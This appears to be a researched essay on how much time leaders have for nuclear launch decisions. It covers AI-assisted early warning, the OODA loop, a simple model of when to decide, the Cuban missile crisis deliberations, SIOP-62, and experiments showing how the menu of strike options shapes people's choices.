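Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to be used mainly for warning and for supporting decision makers. They think software could combine data from several sensors to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. In 2025, US Strategic Command called AI central to modernising the command system but insisted that people would keep the final decision on nuclear use. Many details are secret, so Saltini and colleagues infer much of this from official statements and the work of research centres.

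In Blair's timeline, saving time would be most valuable between minutes 10 and 15, when crews confirm the attack by radar. If software reduced that step to one minute, the president would have six minutes with a confirmed warning instead of two. However, some of the delay may come from waiting for missiles to rise into the radars' view, which software cannot shorten. Faster work before minute 10 would also give her more time, but during that added time she would have evidence from only one kind of sensor.

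Larger gains in decision time are possible before anyone launches. Software that learned the normal movements of an adversary's submarines and mobile missiles might notice a change days ahead, restoring some of the vigilance that American analysts had in the Cold War. A president warned two days before she needed an option could use that time to question the ones she was given. But the software might mistake an exercise for preparation for war, and the American response might then alarm the adversary.

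Combining sensor data could also weaken the two-sensor rule. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors were working properly and the fault was in computers that handled the warning. Officers found the error by checking the sensors. If one AI model merges infrared and radar data into a single confidence score, a fault in the model could make two independent sources appear to agree. Crews would need to see the separate readings and have time to check them. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as tightly linked, so a warning error could also affect the options and the targets.

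An attacker could exploit the same weakness. Chambers and colleagues worried in 2019 that a third party might hack the warning system and insert false data. The 1979 test scenario looked convincing on screen but did not appear in the satellite data. A more capable forger would try to make the satellite and radar data match. It might be easier to forge the context, with fake orders, intercepted messages or video of missiles leaving their bases. In the invented example above, raising the estimated chance of an attack from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 made the same alarm believable. Forged evidence could raise the estimate that much without any tampering with the sensors. A president deciding whether to launch under attack would not have time to check it.

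Adversaries can also use AI to speed up their own planning, which would leave fewer hours to notice their preparations. Saltini and colleagues point out that China can adopt new technology quickly because it has less Cold War equipment to replace. New weapons such as cruise missiles and manoeuvring hypersonic vehicles are also harder for present sensors to track. If planners use the minutes that AI saves to keep up with these weapons, the president may still have only six or seven minutes to decide.

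## When deliberation is worth more than speed

A leader who gains a few minutes from better sensors or faster software can act sooner or think longer. Armed forces have mostly wanted to act sooner. Their best-known argument for this comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot.

### Boyd's cycle and the case for speed

Boyd described a fight as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients (makes sense of what it has seen), decides and acts. Soldiers call this the OODA loop. According to INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, the idea came from his study of why F-86 fighters did so well against MiG-15s in the Korean War. Differences in armament, speed, manoeuvrability and training could not explain the results, so Boyd pointed to the F-86's cockpit, which gave its pilot a much wider view and so a better idea of where his opponent would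 go next. A pilot who keeps getting through the cycle first leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already changed.

Strategic decisions can also reward speed. Some options expire. For example, missiles in silos can be launched only before incoming warheads land. An adversary may also move first. If an army seizes a border province overnight, the defender can no longer deter the invasion and has to decide whether to fight to reverse it.

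Boyd's argument was about more than speed, though many people have read it as simply "faster is better". In *Shaping and Adapting*, Tremblay, a Marine Corps officer, complains that training has come to emphasise absolute speed and efficiency over relative speed and effectiveness. Scholarship quoted in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) makes the same distinction and adds that changing the rhythm can be as useful as keeping it fast, because it stops the enemy from recognising a pattern. In an example from Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, side B acts fast but in the wrong direction, which helps side A. Boyd would have called A the quicker side because it controlled the pace of events.

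The history of the term may explain some of the confusion. Boyd was talking about "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, but as late as 1989 he still described four steps in a row, which look like something to finish quickly. He sketched the loop itself only in the 1990s.

AI could make orientation easier to skip. Homeland Security Newswire's *Untying the Ooda Loop* describes armed forces merging observation and orientation into one automated step, on the way to a system that moves directly from prediction to action based on an algorithm's confidence score. That may be the only way to respond to an incoming drone in time. But in a strategic decision, orientation includes working out what the other side wants, which a confidence score for a target doesn't measure.

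### What waiting can buy

Waiting is worth more before an irreversible act, such as launching a ballistic missile, than before one that can often be corrected, such as a fighter pilot's wrong turn. Waiting can also bring new facts, such as another day's photographs. If leaders have not settled what they want to achieve, a fast analysis may only help them achieve the wrong thing. Waiting can even save time, as in car design, where delaying a decision can shorten the whole project if the engineers never have to revisit it.

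A simple model with invented numbers puts these considerations together. Suppose a leader must choose between two plans and at first can do no better than toss a coin. After t minutes of study, her chance of choosing correctly is

1 − 0.5e^(−t/τ),

where τ measures how slowly she learns. If τ is 10 minutes, her chance rises from 50 percent to about 82 percent after ten minutes and 93 percent after twenty, so each minute teaches her less than the one before. A right choice is worth G = 100 and each minute of delay costs c. She should stop when another minute of study would gain her exactly what it costs, which happens at

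t = τ·ln(0.5G/(cτ)).

| | Best time to decide | Chance of being right | Value after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 10, c = 1 | 16 minutes | 90% | 74 |
| Faster analysis: τ = 5, c = 1 | 11.5 minutes | 95% | 83.5 |
| Cheaper delay: τ = 10, c = 0.1 | 39 minutes | 99% | 95 |

If delay causes a loss of 5 or more per minute and τ is 10, she should decide at once and accept even odds.

The table makes reducing the harm from delay look better than speeding up analysis because it cuts c by nine-tenths and τ only by half. In this model the final value depends on the product of c and τ, so halving either one raises it to 83.5. Faster analysis lets her decide sooner, while less harmful delay lets her take longer. Which is the better improvement to pursue depends on whether c or τ can be cut further. Software might analyse missile tracks a hundred times faster, but it can't make an adversary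 reveal his intentions that much sooner. Having forces that survive an attack can reduce the harm from waiting from catastrophic to small.

Faster analysis can even make things worse if an organisation shortens the meeting too much in response. With τ at 5, a leader who has to decide after three minutes ends up with about 70, less than the 74 she had with the slower tools and sixteen minutes. She breaks even at about four minutes.

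Waiting is more attractive when a choice is irreversible. Suppose a wrong choice loses 900 instead of being worth nothing. With τ at 10, c at 1, and the same deadline and analysis, the best time to decide moves from 16 minutes to 39.

A steady cost of delay, as in Aghion and Tirole's model of urgent decisions, is a poor fit for a decision window that closes suddenly. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated production line, where a program has to spot defective parts before they reach a fixed point on the conveyor. A late decision counts for nothing because the part goes through by default. Once the delay reached 400 milliseconds, the better of two programs did exactly as badly as the worse one. When the timing varied at random by up to 50 milliseconds, the better program was late for 30 percent of the parts at a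 delay of 360 milliseconds. A leader who isn't sure when her window closes likewise has to finish early.

When there is a hard deadline and waiting does no harm before it, halving τ improves the chance of being right exactly as much as doubling the time. A leader with seven minutes and a τ of 10 has a 75 percent chance of being right. Cutting τ to 5 or extending the time to 14 minutes raises that chance to 88 percent.

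The model assumes that enough study always leads to the right answer, but some facts stay hidden however long people talk. If the leader's chance of being right could never rise above 80 percent, the best time to decide would fall from 16 minutes to 11. The model also assumes that the options and the aim are fixed from the start, and that faster analysis leaves the leader's judgement intact. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) dispute this last assumption in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They argue that commanders develop judgement by exercising it, so a tool that does the analysis for them may gradually make their judgement worse.

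### The first day of the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American photographs revealed that the Soviet Union was building sites in Cuba for medium-range missiles that could reach much of the eastern United States. President Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October and secretly recorded many of the discussions that followed. The recordings are a better guide to those discussions than the memoirs are. The historian Sheldon Stern argues in History News Network that they show *Thirteen Days*, the famous memoir by the president's brother Robert, to be unreliable.

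On the first morning of the Cuban missile crisis, most of the advisers who spoke leaned towards bombing. In the JFK Library transcript, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, insists that any air strike come before the missiles were ready, because nobody could promise to destroy them all before one was launched. He also wanted to hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear storage sites, and expected perhaps two or three thousand Cuban casualties. The military advisers mentioned a blockade mainly as a way to keep out replacements after the bombing. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, set out a slower alternative of diplomatic pressure and warnings to allies.

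Near the end of the meeting, Kennedy said that "we're going to take out these, uh, missiles" and left open only whether to do more. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, asked whether he had definitely ruled out a political approach and said he thought they should prepare one. At lunchtime, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged Kennedy to try a peaceful solution first, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*.

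By that evening, the list of options had grown. In the transcript of the second meeting, the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba*, McNamara described a course between diplomacy and bombing: open surveillance of Cuba, a blockade against further offensive weapons, and a threat to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba moved against the United States. He admitted that it had major defects. Later, he told the other advisers that it didn't seem very acceptable, "but wait until you work on the others".

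The evening recording also shows that the morning's options were incomplete. McNamara acknowledged that nobody had drawn up a specific plan for a strike limited to the missiles and nuclear storage sites, although Kennedy had said that morning that he was certain to take that option. The Joint Chiefs would have preferred no military action at all to such a limited strike. Kennedy thought it less likely to lead to a wider war, and told the meeting not to let the Chiefs "knock us out on this one".

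McNamara also complained that the government had not considered the consequences. He asked what kind of world they would live in after the first hundred bombing flights, and how they would stop at that point. He wanted the State and Defense departments to write down each plan with its likely results, and to record both views where they disagreed.

The group had not agreed on what the problem was, either. When Bundy asked how much the missiles changed the strategic balance, McNamara reported that the Chiefs thought "substantially" and that he thought "not at all". He later called the matter a domestic political problem, since Kennedy had publicly promised to act if Cuba acquired offensive weapons. Only an attack would destroy the missiles, but a blockade and a threat might be enough if the aim was to be seen to act and to prevent the missiles' use. The blockade became a serious option partly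 because someone had questioned whether the aim was to destroy the missiles.

They had time for this discussion because the real deadlines were days away. Marshall Carter, the deputy head of the CIA, estimated the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks, though one might be ready much sooner. McNamara thought the secret would hold for about a week. Bombing could begin on Saturday, 20 October, and Kennedy would not have to give the order until the day before. The Air Force could prepare its target folders in the meantime, so waiting did not rule out a strike.

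### How the blockade won, and what nobody knew

More options appeared over the following days. John McCone, the head of the CIA, proposed giving the Soviet and Cuban leaders 24 hours to start dismantling the missiles, with a massive surprise strike if they refused. By 18 October opinion had moved towards a blockade, and Kennedy recorded the change in notes he dictated that night. The Joint Chiefs still wanted to bomb. Kennedy settled on the blockade on 20 October, and the next day Air Force commanders told him they could not guarantee that even a large strike would destroy every missile. He announced the blockade on 22 October while preparations to attack continued.

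As advocates of a strike had pointed out from the start, a blockade did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. Work on the sites continued, and some missiles became operational during the crisis. McNamara had said he would advise against bombing once that happened, so delay did use up an option. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

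Kennedy's advisers did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba also had roughly a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they could have used against an invasion force. McNamara and his former colleagues learned of them only in 1992, at a conference in Havana. On the first evening, Bundy thought it unlikely that Khrushchev would give Castro nuclear warheads, and he was right in the narrow sense that Soviet officers kept control of them. There were also about 40,000 Soviet troops on the island, far more than American intelligence had estimated.

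Nearly two weeks of deliberation did not uncover this. In the model's terms, more study could not raise the ceiling on the leader's chance of being right. The extra days did produce a choice that depended less on the missing fact. An invasion force would have run into those weapons, while a blockade kept American troops off the beaches and let Kennedy lift it, tighten it or attack later. When important facts are likely to stay hidden, deliberation is most useful if it produces a plan that leaves room for error.

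### Whether luck explains the outcome

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had argued for an air strike, later credited the result to "plain dumb luck". McNamara also came to say that luck had prevented nuclear war. The events of 27 October support their view. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, American destroyers harassed a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo until another officer talked him out of it. The submarine incident counts particularly against the deliberators, because it happened while the navy was enforcing the blockade they had chosen.

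Kennedy and his advisers were also lucky to have time to deliberate. If the spy plane had flown two weeks later, or a newspaper had printed the story on the first day, Kennedy might have had to choose from only the options raised that first morning.

The peaceful end of the crisis is weak evidence of how much the choice of a blockade mattered. If, to use invented numbers, the blockade carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear war and an immediate strike carried 40 percent, the choice would have been enormously important, yet peace would still have followed a strike 60 percent of the time. Better evidence for deliberation is what the Americans learned afterwards about the forces in Cuba, which makes an invasion look much more dangerous than it did to the people considering it. On that evidence, Kennedy improved the odds of avoiding war but still needed luck.

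### Experiments on hurried decisions

Unlike historical cases, experiments can separate the effect of time from everything else that happened. Several researchers have run them on doctors, who make difficult judgements under pressure and whose answers others can check. *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (2016) describes an experiment in which 42 senior trainee physicians at three Saudi hospitals diagnosed eight written cases. The researchers made a randomly chosen group feel that they were falling behind. That group had an average accuracy score of 0.33, against 0.51 for the others, or 37 percent more errors. An analysis after the fact suggested that the harm was limited to doctors of intermediate experience and cases that were not too difficult.

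In *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*, ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues later looked for the reason by randomly assigning 75 trainees to diagnose eight cases with or without time pressure. The hurried trainees did worse and felt more stress. According to a summary of the study, they also came up with fewer possible diagnoses. That is a serious loss for a leader who has to write her own options, because under pressure she may start comparing them without having thought of the right one.

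Other studies found no such harm from time pressure. In *the influence of time pressure and case complexity on physicians* (2016), complex cases greatly reduced accuracy, but time pressure did not affect it. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* mentions two more studies that failed to reproduce the harm. One of them compared 46 emergency physicians with 152 less experienced doctors and found that experience affected the results. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, the framing of a case affected whether emergency physicians thought of the intended diagnosis, while time pressure had no clear effect. Small samples may have hidden an effect in some of these studies. Mild pressure may also do little harm to experts, who can often recognise a good answer without comparing many, as *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats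 in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) explains.

Time matters more clearly when people need to look something up. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues had 109 medical students, doctors and nurses answer 16 clinical questions from memory and then again with a search engine for medical papers, with three, six or nine minutes to search per question (*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, 2020). When participants felt they had plenty of time, searching raised their correct answers from 36 to 65 percent. When they felt rushed, it raised them only from 31 to 41 percent, and they more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The comparison is based on how rushed participants said they felt, so part of the gap may come from hard questions that made them feel rushed.

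Haste can also change what people want to do. *Shooting From the Hip* (Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, 2025) combined a time-pressure experiment with a survey of thinking styles and an analysis of texts by American foreign policy leaders during the Cold War. It found support for the idea that people favour deterrence when they rely on gut feeling, and diplomacy and cooperation when they think carefully. Kennedy's advisers moved in the same direction between 16 and 20 October, though they also learned more about the missiles in that time. If the pattern is general, a short deadline would push a leader towards threats even before any adviser spoke.

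People in a hurry may also hold on to what they already believe. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) cites one study in which criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on their earlier beliefs than on new evidence, and another that found a similar effect on legal judgements. A third study, of software testers, found no significant effect. In a missile alert, haste could reinforce what the crews and the leader already expected.

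### When longer thought goes wrong

The largest body of evidence comes from chess, and at first sight it favours speed. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) compared more than 80,000 moves by top professionals with the choices of a chess program far stronger than any human. For each extra minute players spent on a move, they were about two percentage points less likely to play the program's best move.

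This doesn't mean that players would do better by thinking less, because they chose how long to think and spent longest on positions they found hard. An obvious recapture takes seconds and is usually right, while a player may study an unclear position for twenty minutes and still get it wrong. Sunde and colleagues adjusted for measures of difficulty, which reduced the drop but did not remove it. They also found that, for a given thinking time, players with more time left on the clock chose better, by roughly two percentage points for every extra half hour. This may be because players with plenty of time feel less stress.

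The chess results suggest that if a leader has gone back and forth between the same two options for an hour, the choice is probably close or depends on something she can't find out, and another hour may not help. Sunde and colleagues also cite a laboratory study by Gill and Prowse in which people who thought for longer than usual made worse decisions.

More study sometimes raises confidence without improving accuracy. In a 1965 experiment, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, some of them clinical psychologists, a young man's life story in four instalments. After each one they answered the same 25 questions about him. Their accuracy stayed below 30 percent, but their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent. A leader whose briefings had the same effect would feel readier to act after each one without being more likely to be right.

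Members of a close group can also want agreement so much that they stop testing the plan, which the psychologist Irving Janis called **groupthink** in the 1970s. His leading example was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which the United States landed a small force of Cuban exiles who were defeated within days. Kennedy's new administration had nearly three months to examine the plan, far longer than it had in the missile crisis, and approved it anyway. Many of the same people took part in both decisions.

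Janis attributed the difference to how the advisers worked. In 1962 they argued over rival plans in separate groups, and Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so people would speak more freely. Critics reply that Janis knew how each case ended before he judged how well the group deliberated, and laboratory tests of groupthink have given mixed results. The comparison still casts doubt on the idea that time alone improves a decision. The recording of 16 October supports Janis on one point, because the useful work that evening came from people asking what would happen after a strike and insisting that disagreements be written down.

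### When to act and when to wait

Boyd's advice fits best when the aim is clear, mistakes are easy to correct and the opponent keeps moving. A mediocre decision now can then be better than a good one later, because people learn by acting. An air defence crew facing a stream of drones is in this position. So is a leader whose option will really disappear, if losing it would be worse than choosing it by mistake.

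Deliberation is worth more time when the action can't be undone, new information is coming, or advisers disagree about the purpose, but only if it changes something. If an hour of discussion has produced no new option, fact or objection, the leader has probably had most of the benefit.

A leader can often act fast and still have time to deliberate by deciding on the parts of a plan separately. In 1962 Kennedy let the Air Force prepare quickly for a strike on Cuba while he put off the irreversible order to attack. A leader can likewise move bombers away from vulnerable bases before deciding whether to use them. Such steps are dangerous if the adversary sees them and mistakes them for the start of an attack. McNamara assured Kennedy that preparing the strike would not in itself risk revealing the preparations.

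A deadline also usually applies to one option rather than to the whole decision. On 16 October, the missiles were getting close to ready, which set a deadline for bombing them but not for a blockade or a message to Khrushchev. Someone who tells a leader that time is running out should therefore be able to say which option is about to be lost and which would remain.

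## Choosing quickly from a prepared menu

On 13 September 1961, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed President Kennedy on what he could order in a nuclear war. The plan was the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, called SIOP-62 because planners wrote it for fiscal year 1962. The government later released most of the text, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961), which gives an unusually full picture of a president's menu of options.

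### Fourteen options that were nearly one

SIOP-62 had fourteen options, which differed in how much time the forces had to prepare. Option 1 was suited to a surprise attack that gave 15 minutes' warning, and used only the 1,004 bombers and missiles on alert, which carried 1,685 weapons. After six hours of preparation, 1,658 bombers and missiles would be ready. Option 14 required at least 14 hours and used all 2,244, with 3,267 weapons. More warning meant a larger attack, but every option was meant to destroy a mixture of nuclear forces, command centres and cities in the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

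The president would authorise the attack and say what to hold back. The Joint Chiefs would then choose among the fourteen options and set the hour. The president could attack first or in retaliation, and he could spare targets in the Soviet Union's satellite states, apart from their defences. Lemnitzer acknowledged that the president could also order the forces to spare other kinds of target, such as cities, but warned that carrying out only part of a plan "designed for execution as a whole" would involve grave risks.

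Planners and Eisenhower had done much of the choosing before Kennedy took office. The planners had cut a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 and grouped those around 1,060 aiming points. An earlier study had compared attacks on military targets, on cities and industry, and on a mixture of the two. Eisenhower approved the mixture in February 1960, so Kennedy inherited a menu with only one of the three options. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) reports Eisenhower saying that the first report he received on the finished plan frightened the devil out of him.

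Estimates of the deaths vary. Burr gives a figure of 285 million from the full attack, citing the writer Fred Kaplan, who saw navy files that the government later closed again. The full title of Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also lists 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles, for a total of about 214 million. The head of the Marine Corps objected that the plan treated every communist country alike, whether or not it had joined the war.

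Lemnitzer argued for keeping the plan whole. Early strikes would clear a path through air defences for later bombers, so cancelling one part would endanger another. Weapons held back might not survive. About 800 of the aiming points were military, but many were close to cities, and fallout would kill millions of people even if the United States spared the cities. The Soviet Union might therefore not recognise a limited attack as limited. He also argued that a country just hit by a nuclear strike could manage only a simple response, and that too many options would cause confusion.

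These were real difficulties with the forces of 1961, but some of them came from how planners had designed the attack. Each wave depended on the one before, and the plan could not be reworked quickly after the president gave the order. Kennedy heard the results of those design choices as reasons not to ask for anything else.

Kennedy did have a second source of options in Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff. Kaysen argued that month that SIOP-62 predated the crisis over Berlin and might not fit it, and White House staff worked out a smaller strike. *Memorandum for General Parker* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961), written five days before the briefing, described Kaysen's job as presumably temporary but reported that he was said to have considerable influence. On 19 September, according to the National Security Archive, General Maxwell Taylor presented Kennedy with a summary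 of Kaysen's paper. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a rival plan gave the president an alternative to the military's proposal.

The revised plan, SIOP-63, added the option of striking only military targets. It was still so destructive that one insider quoted by Burr called its options "five choices for massive retaliation".

### What is known about the satchel

For more than two years, Kennedy had the authority to order the nuclear war plan, but his satchel contained no summary of it. The day before his inauguration, Eisenhower and an aide showed him the satchel's contents, which were mostly emergency papers, including one for calling Congress into special session and one for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. According to Burr (2025) in *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*, details of the war plans came later.

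An August 1962 memo by Kennedy's naval aide records that Lemnitzer had told the president he could not carry out the SIOP without consulting the Defense Department. The satchel therefore "contained no information" of a kind that the censors have blacked out. The memo appears in an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. After a briefing on SIOP-63 that September, Lemnitzer suggested keeping the president's copy of the briefing book in the Joint Chiefs' war room, because the plan changed often and someone could bring the book to the White House in a few minutes. In an attack with 15 minutes' warning, fetching the book would have used up much of the time for reading it.

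Kennedy received the SIOP Execution Handbook in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Booklets in the satchel used cartoons and colours to explain the attack options and their estimated casualties. The National Security Archive quotes the journalist William Manchester, who wrote that the pages looked like comic books so that an aide could quickly tell the president how many people would die from "Retaliation Able, Retaliation Baker, Retaliation Charlie". The Archive doubts some of Manchester's details, but if he was right about the names, every option he listed was a strike.

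The current contents of the president's nuclear briefcase are secret. TIME describes a "Black Book" of launch options that covers which targets to strike, with which weapons and when. Outsiders can't tell whether the book includes an option to wait. Burr mentions reports of communications equipment and a tablet linked to the warning systems.

It is also unclear how well presidents know the book. William Gulley, who once ran the White House Military Office, wrote that most presidents took little interest in the satchel and seldom asked what had changed. He thought the satchel left as many questions open as it settled, because a president under attack would have only minutes to make complex choices among the options. Jimmy Carter, who studied nuclear planning in detail, may have been an exception.

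### Fifteen minutes in virtual reality

Political scientist Sharon Weiner and disarmament researcher Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation to see how people choose in those minutes. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that holds the president's identification codes. The player takes the part of the president. An alarm sounds, an officer leads the way to a secure room, and a clock starts counting down from 15 minutes. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a voice from Strategic Command that tells the player to decide before the time runs out.

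In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Borger (2021) reports that the player has three sheets of paper, each with a plan for a nuclear strike. The mildest would kill at least five million people and the most severe up to 45 million. While playing, Borger had trouble concentrating on the details because people were shouting at him through an earpiece and from the screens.

Weiner and Kütt ran the simulation with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021. An often-repeated figure is that 90 percent of 79 participants launched. Borger also reports that very few people declined to respond. But Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the work, gives no percentages in its summary, and the public description of the data that Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited as *Nuclear Biscuit* covers transcripts and interviews but gives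 no launch rate. The 90 percent figure is therefore best treated as unconfirmed. If it is right, about 71 people launched and eight did not, and the true rate for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 81 to 95 percent.

Even if the figure were confirmed, its cause would be unclear. The players faced an alarm, a clock, an instruction to decide and a list of three strikes all at once, and any of these could have pushed them towards launching. They also had 15 minutes, more than the roughly seven that Blair's timeline gives a president to deliberate, although their 15 minutes included the briefing. Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, helped to design and fund the project. Its involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a good reason to want the figures published in full.

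### What happens when the list changes

Weiner and several colleagues, including Kütt and the psychologist Paul Slovic, also ran a survey experiment in which some people chose from a list of three nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others saw the list with an added option not to launch. More people declined to launch when the list included that option, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some of those who declined would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that without the listed option, these people would not have thought, under pressure, to reject all three strikes and ask for something else.

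*Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, 2026) reports that many people choose "no launch" when they see that option, and most choose some form of retaliation when they don't. A simpler explanation for this effect is that people who answer surveys usually assume they have to tick one of the boxes. A president doesn't have to, so the effect could be smaller in a real crisis. The article gives no sample size or percentages, so readers can't tell how large the effect was even in the survey. It lists the study, *Choosing to use nuclear weapons*, as a manuscript.

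*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) gives full numbers from a larger survey, but that survey tested a different change. It asked 2,957 American adults about an imaginary war with Iran that the United States was sure to win. People could continue the ground war, losing a stated number of American soldiers, or end it with a nuclear strike on a city, so they always had a non-nuclear option.

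At first, half the participants could choose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half could choose one that would kill two million. Later in the survey, everyone saw both strikes and the ground war together.

| | Offered the smaller strike first | Offered the larger strike first |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | | |
| Ground war | 68.4% | 72.4% |
| Nuclear strike | 31.6% | 27.6% |
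| **Later choice, with both strikes on the list** | | |
| Ground war | 67.8% | 60.0% |
| Smaller strike | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Larger strike | 4.0% | 5.1% |

In the group that first saw the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent once a smaller strike was available. Those who changed their minds included 169 people who had preferred the ground war. One participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

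Some of this rise is sensible. Someone who thinks two million deaths are too many, but 100,000 are acceptable to save American soldiers, ought to switch when the smaller strike appears. But the two groups still differed at the end, when both had the same three options and the same information. By then, 40 percent of one group and 32 percent of the other chose a nuclear strike. People were randomly assigned which strike to see first, so the most likely cause of the gap is the order of the options, with the smaller strike looking better to people who had already considered a far worse one.

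The survey's direct test did not find a decoy effect, which was how news coverage explained the result. A decoy is an unattractive option that makes a similar but better one more popular, as an overpriced medium popcorn does for the large. When people who had first seen the smaller strike were also offered the larger one, support for nuclear use hardly changed. Of those who had first chosen the smaller strike, 9.3 percent switched to the ground war, perhaps because the comparison made them think harder about the deaths, and 11.6 percent switched to the larger strike.

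People's choices also depended on how the survey described the alternative to a strike. When the alternative involved political trouble at home but no American deaths, about one person in seven chose a nuclear strike. When it meant continuing the war and losing 100 American lives, more than one in five did. At 40,000 American deaths, half of the people who were offered the smaller strike chose it. A single sentence about what happens without a strike can therefore change people's choices as much as the list of strikes does.

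### Students, the public and presidents

Unlike presidents, students and paid survey volunteers have no advisers and no responsibility for the result, and nobody dies if they choose badly. The people in the Iran survey weren't facing an incoming attack either.

The comparison is fairer than it looks in one respect, though, because a president has also never made this decision, and if Gulley was right, most presidents know little about the options. Daniel Post, a researcher on the survey who used to advise on nuclear strikes at Strategic Command, thinks the way a staff lists the options could change a real decision too.

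Officials' views on nuclear use can also shift for reasons unrelated to the military situation. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes a survey experiment with British parliamentarians and government employees in Britain and the United States. Participants were more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first, against a country that had none, when they learned that the public supported it. This suggests that a briefing could change officials' views on nuclear use, although the study didn't vary the menu of options, and politicians may have a legitimate reason to care about public support.

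Averages are also a poor guide to how a single person will choose. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, researchers counted how many of eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, each participant held. The most punitive third were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as the least punitive. The order of the options might strongly influence one president and have no effect on another, and the staff who write the menu may not know which kind of president they are serving.

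### The option that officials did not expect a president to take

Military staffs sometimes include an extreme option that they expect the leader to reject. In January 2020, the New York Times reported that American officials had done this with the option of killing Qassem Soleimani, the general in charge of Iran's military operations abroad. According to the report, they put it on the list they gave President Trump after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. They considered it the most extreme choice and didn't think he would take it. On 28 December he rejected it and approved air strikes on an Iranian-backed militia. A few days later, after a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, he chose to kill Soleimani, which stunned the officials.

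The choice on 28 December fits the idea that an extreme option makes a middle one look reasonable. But Trump might have approved the air strikes even without the extreme option, and there is no way to test this. NBC News later reported that he had approved the killing in principle seven months earlier, on condition that Iran caused an American's death. If so, he already knew of the idea, and it wasn't just added to make the other options look mild.

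The case shows the risk of offering a plan that nobody wants carried out, whatever the officials intended. Some of the survey's participants also switched to the larger strike once they could. A new event can make an option attractive days after the leader has rejected it, and by then everyone has heard it described as available.

### When the first workable option is good enough

A president with seven minutes to decide still needs a menu of prepared options, because nobody can work out targets, routes and timing for a new plan in that time. Kennedy's advisers had days in October 1962, and even they started without a specific plan for the limited air strike he preferred. Preparing options beforehand also lets people test them and discard the ones that won't work.

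Research on experts also suggests that a short list need not be a handicap. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, who averaged 23 years of experience, about decisions they had made at fires. The commanders rarely compared options, although Klein had expected them to compare at least two. In more than 80 percent of the decisions, a commander recognised the kind of situation he was in and thought of an action that usually worked. Klein called this a **recognition-primed decision**.

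The commander then imagines carrying out the action. He goes ahead unless he sees a serious problem, in which case he adjusts the plan or thinks of another. In one of Klein's cases, a rescue team found a woman hanging semi-conscious over the supports of a motorway sign. Their lieutenant thought of the standard harness, pictured the team trying to sit her up to put it on, and realised she might fall. He rejected two more methods in the same way, then settled on a belt that firefighters wear on ladders, without ever ranking the four methods against one another.

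Choosing quickly works only for people who have learned what usually succeeds. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for studying errors of judgement, disagreed for years about how far to trust expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two requirements. The situation must be regular enough for its early signs to indicate what will happen. The person must also have had long practice, with feedback quick and clear enough to learn from. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either requirement is met.

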